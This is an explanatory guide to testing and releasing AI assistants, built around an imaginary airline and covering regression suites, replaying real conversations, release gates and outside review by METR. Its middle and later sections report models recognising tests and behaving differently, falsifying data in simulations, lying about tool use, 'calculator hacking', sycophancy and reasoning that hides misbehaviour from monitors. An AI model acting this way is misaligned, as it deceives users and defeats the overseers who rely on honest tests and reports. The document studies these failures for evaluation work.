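An ablation test removes one part of a system and measures what changes. To test a prompt, the airline would run its suite on the full prompt, then remove one line and rerun the same cases, restoring that line before removing the next. If scores rise without a line, the line was hurting performance. If nothing changes, the line may be unnecessary, or the suite may lack a case that depends on it.

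Prompt lines can also interact. Suppose two lines tell the assistant to get approval for refunds above $500. Removing either one alone has no effect, so an engineer might delete both as useless, and the assistant would stop asking for approval. Anthropic found that its length limit did harm when combined with other prompt changes. The airline should test related lines together as well as separately, and rerun the suite on the final prompt.

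Testing many lines produces false alarms. If a prompt has 40 harmless lines and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, about two lines will appear to matter by chance. The airline should check any surprising result with new trials. Detecting a 3% loss also takes hundreds of cases, as the earlier calculations showed, so a check on 50 cases gives little reassurance.

### Silent changes and retired models

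A company that rents its model can't control when the supplier changes it. Chishti and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends requesting a fixed version of the model where the supplier offers one, rerunning the test suite after even minor updates, and watching live measurements for sudden shifts. It also recommends canary cases, a few tests chosen to reveal changes in the model's characteristic behaviour.

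Keeping the model version fixed doesn't prevent changes on the servers that run it. In 2025, server faults at Anthropic changed Claude's output without any new model version, so the airline should run its canary cases every day, even when nobody has announced a change.

The supplier eventually withdraws the old version. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models but may give as little as two weeks for previews, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for public models. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched public GitHub projects for code changes that moved away from retired models, and estimated that 82% came after the shutdown date. Reviewers classed 40% of the genuine late changes as repairs to a live product and another 45% as planned changes that mentioned no breakage, so the 82% figure doesn't measure how many products broke.

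Longer notice seems to help. An estimated 89% of moves away from Anthropic's retired models came late, compared with about 13% of moves away from OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice. But leaving the Assistants API meant rewriting code instead of changing a model's name, and that extra work may also have encouraged planning.

About 8% of the genuine migrations involved a silent failure. In one project, the code caught the error from the missing model and told every user that their dog was a golden retriever. The airline's assistant could fail similarly by replying "Sorry, this ticket is nonrefundable" when a model call fails. To test for this, the airline can make the model unavailable in a test copy of the assistant and check that the assistant hands the customer to an employee and alerts an engineer.

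Few teams seem to measure what a replacement model does. Kim found that only 4.5% of the change descriptions mentioned an evaluation or regression suite, though 11% of the changes added some kind of check to the code. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a more careful method from the company Tursio. Engineers run a set of migration tests on the new model, rewrite the prompts for the tasks that fail, and repeat until every test passes. They then run regression tests on the current workload. If any fail, they add the failures to the migration tests and start again. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months. The company says this method cuts the work to a couple of weeks, which would still take up the whole notice period for some preview models.

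### When a suite preserves old mistakes

Teams sometimes build a regression suite by saving the old version's answers and requiring the new version to match them, which turns the old version's errors into requirements. Suppose the airline's assistant has been following last year's policy, which allowed refunds on flexible tickets until a day after departure. After engineers load the current policy, the assistant correctly refuses a refund to a customer who cancels an hour after departure. The test against the saved answer would then fail, and someone might restore the outdated policy to make it pass.

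Each expected answer should therefore cite the policy clause that justifies it. When the policy changes, the airline should update the affected cases before it tests the assistant. Saved answers are still useful for finding differences to inspect. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes measuring how often two versions choose different types of outcome, such as answering, declining or escalating. The paper points out that a difference isn't necessarily a failure, since the update may have improved the decision. The measure misses a change from a $300 refund to a $200 one because both are the same type of outcome.

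A specialist can examine the airline's 40 apparent losses without knowing which version produced which answer. Suppose 25 are real losses, the expected answer was out of date in 10, and both answers are acceptable in 5. The old version was right in 890 cases, not 900, so the negative flip rate is 25/890, or 2.8%. But a team that checks only the losses will correct mistakes that count against the new version and miss those that count in its favour. The specialist should also check the 60 gains and a sample of the cases where the versions agreed.

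If engineers keep adjusting the prompt until every case passes, the prompt may come to fit those cases and little else, even if the suite is correct. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on a lasting regression set and on a fresh set that reflects changed conditions. The airline could write new refund cases for every major update and keep them from the engineers who edit the prompt. If the old cases keep passing while results on the new ones get worse, the old cases have become a poor measure of how the assistant treats customers.

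## Replaying real conversations before release

Every case in the imaginary airline's regression suite is there because somebody thought of it or because it had already gone wrong. Test sets written this way don't match real use, so their failure rates don't show how often customers will encounter a failure. Models can also recognise them as tests and may behave differently as a result. A company can reduce both problems by replaying real conversations through a new version before releasing it.

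### Representative and deliberately hard cases

A representative test set is a random sample of what users send, while a deliberately hard one contains cases that testers chose because they expect failures. OpenAI uses a hard set called Challenging Prompts, made up of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compare results on this set with live traffic. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 16.9% of the hard prompts about violence, but to about 14 in 100,000 live messages. On extremism, it failed on none of the hard prompts, but about 5 in 100,000 live replies broke the rules.

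A hard set built from old failures also makes any new version look better than it is. Suppose the airline's old and new assistants each mishandle 1% of requests, and their failures are unrelated. If the airline collects 100 requests that the old assistant got wrong, the new one will fail about one of them and look far better, even though their overall failure rates are the same. OpenAI similarly warns in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that its older models do worse on a fixed set of attacks partly because the attacks were designed to beat older models.

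The airline still needs hard cases to test rules that matter even if they seldom come up, such as never paying an impostor.

### Whether models can tell a test from real use

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that an interaction is a test. It can make test results better or worse than the model's behavior in real use. A model may behave well because it expects to be graded, or carelessly because it concludes that its actions have no real consequences.

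One way to measure whether models can tell tests from real use is to ask them about transcripts. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether the requester seemed to have a genuine need, and scored the transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test. They then calculated how likely a random test transcript was to score higher than a random real one, where guessing gives 0.5. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Models may detect tests less often when they aren't asked.

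Another way is to look for remarks such as "this appears to be a test" in the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Sonnet 5 model made such remarks significantly more often than earlier models. The testing organisation Apollo Research found such remarks in 50.6% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at the highest reasoning effort.

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so some researchers look at its internal activity instead. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined both the responses and the internal activity of six open models. In every model, a simple measure of internal activity distinguished test prompts from real ones better than chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts showed no sign of awareness in the text, and the internal measure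 barely predicted which responses did. Counting how often a model mentions being tested can therefore miss many cases where it recognises a test.

Evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal representation of being in a test, which changed how often it complied with harmful requests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models' statements about being in a test have little effect on what the models do. Both can be true, because the first result comes from manipulating awareness directly, while the second suggests that a passing remark about a test often doesn't affect behaviour.

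Even so, awareness of being tested makes good results harder to interpret, as it did in AISI's simulations after the July 2026 incident. Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Astra often mentioned being in a test, and Apollo had only three days, so Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

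### How deployment simulation works

In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which replays recent real conversations through an unreleased model to forecast its behaviour. In one such conversation, a customer might have asked the airline's current assistant about baggage last week, got an answer, and then asked, "And can I still cancel?"

1. **Sample.** The team picks customer messages at random from recent conversations. If it picks the question about cancelling, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message and deletes everything after it.
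2. **Generate.** The candidate model writes the next answer, in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
3. **Search.** An automated audit looks through the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. **Forecast.** The team adds any new kinds to its list and freezes the grader's instructions for each one. If the grader finds an invented fee waiver in 20 of 100,000 answers, the forecast is 20 per 100,000. The team can use these forecasts to decide whether to release the model.
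5. **Compare.** After release, the team runs the same graders on real traffic. It checks whether it missed any kind of failure, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecasts were.

The method replays only one answer per conversation. OpenAI tried several turns in early experiments, but this didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts.

### What the forecasts got right

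Williams and colleagues tested the method on four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. An automatic grader checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate and emotional reliance, and nine involved conduct such as lying about tools.

The simplest question for a release decision is whether a problem will become more or less common. The researchers compared replay with the hard prompts on nine kinds of content across three changes of model. In 13 of these 27 cases, the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the hard prompts in 7 (54%).

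Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a failure rate of 0%, so the set couldn't show any change. That is a weakness of a hard set, but without those three cases, replay would still be right in 9 of 10 and the hard prompts in 7. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, replay was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16. Replay did better on each count, though the samples are too small to say by how much.

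Replay also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Live rate for previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Live rate for GPT-5.4 |
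|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI would have seen from the forecast for lying about tools that the rate was about to triple. In the last three rows, the forecast predicted a change in the wrong direction.

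The replayed conversations were also hard to distinguish from real use. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests, compared with 5.4% of live ones and 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional test sets. The traditional sets were often recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions. Many of the live conversations it mislabelled came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

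This was an easy case for replay, though, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model has to continue conversations containing an older model's replies, which may look unfamiliar. Li and colleagues found that the model behind a conversation affected how much it seemed like a test, and Claude's conversations looked the most like real use. The effect persisted even after they regenerated the last nine messages with a different model. Replay will therefore probably be somewhat less realistic for an airline that switches to another supplier's model.

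### Where the forecasts failed

A team could also forecast by assuming that each rate will stay the same. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but its overall score was no better (*p* = 0.66). Among the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, replay was more accurate in 8, compared with only 3 of the other 9.

OpenAI emphasises the categories with large changes because those matter most for a release, but a team can't know in advance which categories they will be. Replay can still warn of a problem, which the simpler method of assuming no change never does. When replay predicts a sharp rise, though, the team has to work out whether the model has got worse or the replay is wrong.

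The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers' audit found it when they later replayed conversations through that model, so the method could have exposed the problem before release. For GPT-5.4, however, replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming the rate would stay the same would have given 11.0, which was much closer but still too low.

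OpenAI's announcement describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as preregistered, meaning that the researchers filed them publicly before seeing the results. According to the paper, they filed forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved their method and filed new ones on 20 April, a day before they first looked at the live results. They later corrected two mistakes in the figures they were comparing replay with, both of which had made replay look better. With those corrections, replay gave better rate forecasts than the hard prompts in 6 of 9 categories, but the researchers no longer treat this as a confirmed result. The March forecasts didn't beat the assumption of no change.

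### Reproducing the product's tools

To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's live conversations through GPT-5.4. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from the live rates had to come from the replay environment or chance. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

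The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since fixed that software. Tools are a harder problem, because a candidate model might search a website that has changed since the original conversation or edit a file that no longer exists. Giving it access to live systems would also risk real harm.

A second language model played the part of the tools in a test on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees. To make the results realistic, the simulator was given the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool requests and results, and read-only access to network services. A third model then compared a real run with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra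 information, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it. Guessing would give 50%, though a better judge might still have found differences.

OpenAI used the method again before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the simulation was less convincing this time. On 54,218 coding tasks, the judge mistook the simulated run for a real one 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

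Astra had 34 serious flags for misbehaviour on these tasks and Sol had 73. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags, so stated awareness doesn't explain the improvement, though unstated awareness could explain some of it. The flags also depend partly on what a model writes in its reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour.

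### Rare failures, changing users and privacy

Replay can find only failures that occur in the sample. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. Red teaming is better suited to finding rare but severe failures.

Old conversations also show only what people asked the old product. If the airline's new assistant can rebook flights, customers will soon send it requests that don't appear in last month's logs. A strike or a holiday season changes the mix of questions too. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more during the life of one model than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. They suggest replaying the most recent conversations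 available. The replay also stops after one answer, so it can't show how a customer would react.

Privacy rules limit the sample further. For its ChatGPT forecasts, OpenAI used only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models. It automatically removed account details and other identifying information, and published only overall rates. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, developer traffic and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore provide little evidence about those uses. If the airline had to leave out conversations with uploaded receipts, it would need to test those separately.

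### Public conversations for outside testers

Outside researchers don't have access to a company's logs, but they can replay public conversations. WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, collected from people who got free access to ChatGPT models in return for agreeing to publication. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through each of three GPT-5 models. The resulting forecasts were off by 2.44-fold on average, compared with 1.75-fold for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat results correctly showed which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

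*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. WildChat conversations revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the live one, even though they were more than a year older than the model. But individual forecasts could be far off, and the range that covered 95% of them ran from about 11 times too low to about 11 times too high. Errors were about 37 times as large for behaviour connected with tools and longer tasks as for the other categories. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so they have little in common with an agent's work.

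Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misconduct such as fabricating facts only slightly, from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because the grader could no longer compare doubts in the chain of thought with the model's confident answer.

Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four developers and asked an OpenAI model to flag misbehaviour. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two methods ranked them almost identically. The researchers aren't sure why. Ordinary conversations may reveal something about behaviour in extreme situations, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary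 faults. The researchers also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

### What a small company can do

The airline might have only a few thousand conversations a month, far too few to forecast failures that happen a few times in 100,000. At its live rate in GPT-5.4, calculator hacking would appear about once in a sample of 3,000 replies, and there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the sample would contain no cases. But the airline can still use replay to compare two versions on real customer requests.

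*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a form of this called mock replay, which needs no live systems. The new model works through a saved case using the tool results recorded at the time. Software then reports where the new model's observations, inferences and final verdict differ from the original ones. The paper suggests running a batch of 50 cases. That is enough to detect a large change in behaviour but, as the earlier calculations showed, too few to detect a small one.

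When the new assistant makes a request that the old one never made, such as looking up a second booking, the test has no recorded result to return. The airline can answer the request from an isolated copy of the booking system, restored to the date of the conversation. If that isn't possible, the airline should exclude such cases and report how many there were, because the new version behaves most differently in them. When the assistant tries to issue a refund, the test can record the amount and stop.

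Before trusting the results, the airline should replay its current assistant's past conversations with that same assistant and compare the new answers with those customers received. Some will differ by chance, but if the assistant refuses twice as many refunds in the replay as it did live, the replay environment probably has a fault. This check needs no new model and catches the kind of error behind OpenAI's least accurate forecast.

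A small sample goes further if it includes extra cases of the kind that matter most. Suppose refunds make up 5% of conversations. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 50 of them, so the airline instead replays 500 refund conversations and 500 others. If the assistant fails in 4% of the refund conversations and 0.4% of the others, the estimated failure rate for all customers is

0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 0.4% = 0.58%.

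Simply averaging the 1,000 results would give 2.2%, almost four times too high. Weighting each group by its share of real traffic corrects this.

The airline can then write down its forecasts, release the new version and grade a sample of live conversations in the same way. After several updates, it will have a record of how accurate its forecasts were and can judge how far to trust replay. An airline launching its first assistant has no logs to replay, but it can start with questions that customers have emailed to its employees.

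## Who decides on a release and who is responsible for testing

When the imaginary airline has test results and forecasts for a new assistant, somebody has to decide whether to release it to customers. The airline can make much of that decision in advance by writing release gates, which are conditions a version must meet before it may reach users. For example, the assistant might have to handle 3,000 simulated refund requests without paying anyone who failed the identity check.

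### Which failures block a release

A failure should block a release if it does serious harm, breaks the law or is hard to undo. The airline can weigh other failures against the version's improvements. For example, a version that pays fewer wrong refunds but sounds a little stiffer is probably worth releasing.

| Test result | Rule | Who may grant an exception |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant pays a refund without a successful identity check | One confirmed case blocks | Nobody |
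| It skips an employee's approval of a refund above $500 | One confirmed case blocks | Nobody |
| It states a false refund rule | Blocks if more than 1% of answers do so | Head of customer service, in writing |
| It refuses refunds that the policy allows | Blocks if the rate rises by more than 2 points | Head of customer service, in writing |
| A fares specialist objects but has no test result | The release waits for an investigation | Head of customer service, in writing |
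| Its messages sound stiff | The release manager weighs this against improvements | No exception needed |

The airline needs to choose these numbers before anyone sees the results. A team that has worked on a version for two months and scores 94% against a minimum of 95% will easily find reasons why 94% is enough. The airline should also decide in advance what happens when a version crosses a threshold. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model in August 2026 after it crossed a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, which affected work on the model as well as its release.

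A version whose true pass rate is near the threshold can pass or fail by chance. If the airline requires 95 passes on 100 independent cases, a version that would pass 96% of all such cases has a 21% chance of failing, and one that would pass only 93% has a 29% chance of passing. With three attempts on fresh cases, the weaker version's chance of passing at least once rises to 64%. The gate therefore has to include the number of cases and a rule for what happens after a failed run. A sensible rule allows a rerun only after a change to the product or a proven fault in the test, and requires the team to report every run.

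Most gates need someone who can grant exceptions. For example, a security fix may need to go out today even though the fixed version refuses too many valid refunds. The person who grants the exception shouldn't be the one who promised the launch date, and they should record the reason, the exception's end date and any extra monitoring. If the airline waives the same gate every month, either the threshold is wrong or the product has a fault that nobody is fixing.

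Warnings without a number are harder to handle. OpenAI launched its April 2025 update of GPT-4o despite its testers' unease, and had no sycophancy score to weigh against the good results. The airline could, for example, let such a warning delay a release for up to three working days while the tester and an engineer look for evidence. If a fares specialist says that the new assistant gives in too easily, the two of them can write 30 conversations in which a customer insists on a false rule and run them on the old and new versions. If three days isn't enough, the head of customer service decides whether to release and replies to the tester in writing, so that a vague worry can't delay the release indefinitely.

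### One average or several minimums

An average lets strong results make up for weak ones. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes a marketing assistant whose first test run had these results:

| Measure | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a fault | At least 80% | 100% |
| Research conversations in which the assistant kept track of the context | At least 90% | 100% |
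| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | 97% |
| Answers with a source, where one was needed | At least 80% | 50% |
| Time within which 95% of replies arrived | Under 15 seconds | 8.5 seconds |

This version failed the gate because each of the four percentages had its own minimum. The percentages average 87%, so the version would have passed a gate that required an average of 85%, even though half of the answers that needed a source didn't have one.

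Separate minimums also block sound versions more often. If a sound version has a 5% chance of missing each of seven minimums by chance alone, and the misses are independent, it has a 30% chance of missing at least one. The airline should keep its list of minimums short and test each with enough cases.

A failure rate also doesn't distinguish small failures from costly ones. In *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk*, Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke examine 25,400 coding-agent sessions at Apollo Research. The costliest 10% of sessions accounted for 57% of the estimated cost of the agents' mistakes, and the costliest 1% for 20%. A new version can therefore fail less often and still do more harm. The airline should report the total amount wrongly paid as well as the number of wrong payments.

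### A self-testing gate over 38 runs

Maiorano's March 2026 study followed the marketing assistant's gate for four weeks, covering 38 test runs and about 20 releases. The assistant wasn't yet available to customers. Each time developers merged code into the main version, software sent the assistant a set of questions. The set grew from 59 questions to 133 and included ordinary requests, longer conversations, questions about features that don't exist, and attacks.

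The gate promoted a build (one version of the software) that met all five requirements. It rejected a build if any measure fell below 70% of its minimum, which for sources meant below 56%. It held all other builds for engineers to examine. The study calls a rejection a "rollback", but no customer had used the rejected builds.

The gate rejected the first two builds, promoted the other 36 and held none. In both rejected builds, only half of the answers that needed a source had one. A typical run took just under seven minutes, and each extra question added about six seconds, so the team had time to test every change.

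Maiorano then recalculated the decisions with some measures left out. Without the check for sources, the gate would have promoted both "severe" failures. But Maiorano defines a failure as severe if it falls below the gate's rejection line, so this result was inevitable. It shows which measure rejected the builds, but not whether they would have harmed anyone. No promoted build led to a later rejection, but this is also weak evidence because the same gate made all the decisions.

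Human verdicts often differed from the gate's. Two people and an LLM judge labelled 60 answers, 20 of which the gate had failed, without seeing its verdicts. The two people agreed with the gate on 67% and 63% of the answers, with kappas of 0.17 and zero. This was partly because the gate had failed 16 of the 20 for being slow, which a reader can't see in the text. But the LLM judge also rejected 9 of the 40 answers the gate had passed, for faults such as invented features, cut-off text and replies in the wrong language. Maiorano concludes that the gate and the judge catch different faults. If the judge was right about those nine, the gate's average task success rate of 98% was probably too high.

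The airline would need stricter rules, because under this gate a build that failed 30% of its safety tests would be held for review instead of rejected. The check for sources only looked for a citation, so an answer could pass even if its citation didn't support it. The team also wrote its own questions, which Maiorano acknowledges may have biased the results.

Other teams should not copy the rule in the study's published pseudocode, which holds or rejects a build when any measure is below its target. This works for success rates but not for response times, where lower is better. As written, the rule would have stopped all 38 builds because they replied in under 15 seconds. The recorded decisions show that the working gate didn't do this. The airline should test the gate as it would other software, using made-up results that should pass and others that should block.

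### From approval to full release

Badagi and colleagues argue that one passing run is weak evidence and that a team can't treat evaluation as a one-time check. The airline can therefore release an approved version in stages and keep testing at each stage.

Employees can use an assistant before it is released, but one that can take actions can also do harm inside the company, so internal use needs its own approval. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the review before internal deployment.

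The airline then gives the new version to a small random share of customers. As calculated earlier, it needs about 300 refund requests for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that affects 1% of them. If the airline gets 1,000 refund requests a day, that takes 30 days with 1% of customers on the new version, or three days with 10%. A smaller share exposes fewer customers each day but takes longer to reveal a fault. The airline could start at 1% for a few days to catch gross failures and then move to 10%.

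Some failures take time to appear, no matter how many customers there are. If a refund can take five working days to reach a card, nobody will report a missing one on the first day. The airline should wait at least that long before it releases the version to everyone.

During this period, code can check every refund record, while an LLM judge and specialists examine a sample of conversations. Anthropic notes that live monitoring reveals behaviour that artificial tests miss, but only after problems have reached users. Live conversations also have no correct answers to compare against. Complaints are sparse and skew towards severe problems, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that the product is working well. Anthropic recommends sorting user feedback constantly and reading a sample of transcripts every week.

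The airline should decide beforehand what would make it roll back to the old version, and the engineer on duty should be able to roll back without calling a meeting. The airline might switch off the refund tool immediately after one refund without an identity check, but allow a day to investigate if needless refusals double. To roll back, engineers have to restore the old model, prompt, tools and settings together. They should rehearse this, because the supplier may have withdrawn the old model, or the new version may have saved customer notes in a form the old one can't use. A rollback doesn't recover money or correct what the assistant has told people, so somebody also has to find the affected customers.

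Each confirmed failure should have one named owner. The owner writes a test that fails on the faulty version and passes on the repaired one, and adds it to the regression suite. When a team shares this job, each member can assume that somebody else has done it.

### Privacy and the inspection of failures

An engineer investigating a failed refund may need to read the conversation, which could mention an illness, a death or a divorce. Privacy controls slowed Anthropic's search for its 2025 server faults, but without those controls engineers could have read many conversations unrelated to the faults.

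The airline can find many failures without reading any private text. For example, a log of tool calls, amounts and software versions is enough to identify a refund made without an identity check. When the fault is in the wording, software can do most of the reading. When Anthropic searched for test models that had reached the internet, it first scanned about 481 million transcripts for simple signs such as web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the scan flagged. Those transcripts came from sources such as tests and training, but the airline could filter customer conversations similarly, so that employees read very few.

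Automated searches miss problems they weren't designed to find, so the airline also needs trained employees to read a small random sample of conversations, after software has removed names and booking numbers. Removing these details sometimes hides the cause of a problem. For example, if the assistant fails on surnames with an apostrophe, an employee won't see the apostrophe once every surname has been replaced with "Smith". The airline could let a few designated employees open an original conversation for a stated reason, and record each time they do. It can also ask customers who complain for permission to read their original conversations.

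The regression suite shouldn't contain the real conversation, because many people use the suite and it may last for years. The owner can rebuild the case with a fictitious customer, then check that the faulty version still fails it.

### Who should own the tests

Different people can write the cases, maintain the testing software and judge the results.

| Owner | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
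| Central evaluation team | Maintains good tools and applies the same methods to every product | May not know the refund rules well |
| Product team | Knows what has changed and can repair it quickly | Has a stake in launching on time |
| Domain experts, such as fares specialists | Know which answers are right and which mistakes matter | May have little time or experience of testing |
| Independent reviewer | Can question the criteria and report unwelcome results | Depends on others for access |

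Anthropic tried several arrangements for maintaining its tests. In the most effective one, dedicated evaluation teams owned the shared software, while product teams and domain experts wrote most of the cases and ran the tests. Anthropic also encourages product managers and salespeople to contribute cases, because the people closest to users are best placed to define success. Badagi and colleagues likewise recommend shared evaluation tools for companies with several AI systems. This advice comes from experience, and neither source reports how many faults each arrangement catches.

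Testers close to the product see complaints every day, can reproduce a fault within hours, and notice when a test no longer resembles what customers do. Outside testers often have little time and have to rely on what the company gives them. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, had 10 business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release in 2026. METR (2026) based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, and ran only a few tests itself.

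The case for independent testing is that builders want their product to succeed and tend to share the same blind spots. Even preparing for an outside review can expose a fault. Anthropic found the fourth of its unauthorised-access incidents while gathering transcripts to share with METR, after its own search had missed it.

The airline can combine these arrangements. Fares specialists would write the refund cases, the product team would run them, and a central team would maintain the software. An internal auditor who reports to the board could choose some transcripts to inspect and check that nobody changed a threshold after seeing the results.

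### What METR's review added and what it couldn't see

METR's work with Anthropic is a detailed example of outsiders checking a company's judgement of its own product, though it concerns far graver risks than airline refunds. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

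The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. This matters because those abilities are growing. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

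Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and call their review "relatively lightweight". They had no independent way to find evidence that the report left out. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions during that process.

METR soon got more access. The Japanese article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that on 15 October Anthropic announced it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team. Anthropic would have no veto over publication of METR's risk analysis.

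But deeper access didn't give the public all the evidence. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

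The private evidence also showed how a true statement about a threshold can mislead. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but that the true speed-up might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July, but says Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. The airline could avoid this problem by publishing the estimate and its margin of error next to each threshold.

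In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. The comparison is weak on authority, because bank supervisors get their powers from the law.

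METR has published criticism despite its ties. In May 2026, for example, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. But a less closely connected reviewer might have been harsher, and publishing criticism doesn't give METR the power to stop a release.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it's too early to talk of "verifying" or "auditing" claims about whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, because researchers have no settled way to measure this. Cotra wants companies to make their evidence public, because safety standards can't develop from judgements that others can't examine. The airline's auditor has an easier job, because they can settle most questions by checking a written policy and a payment record.

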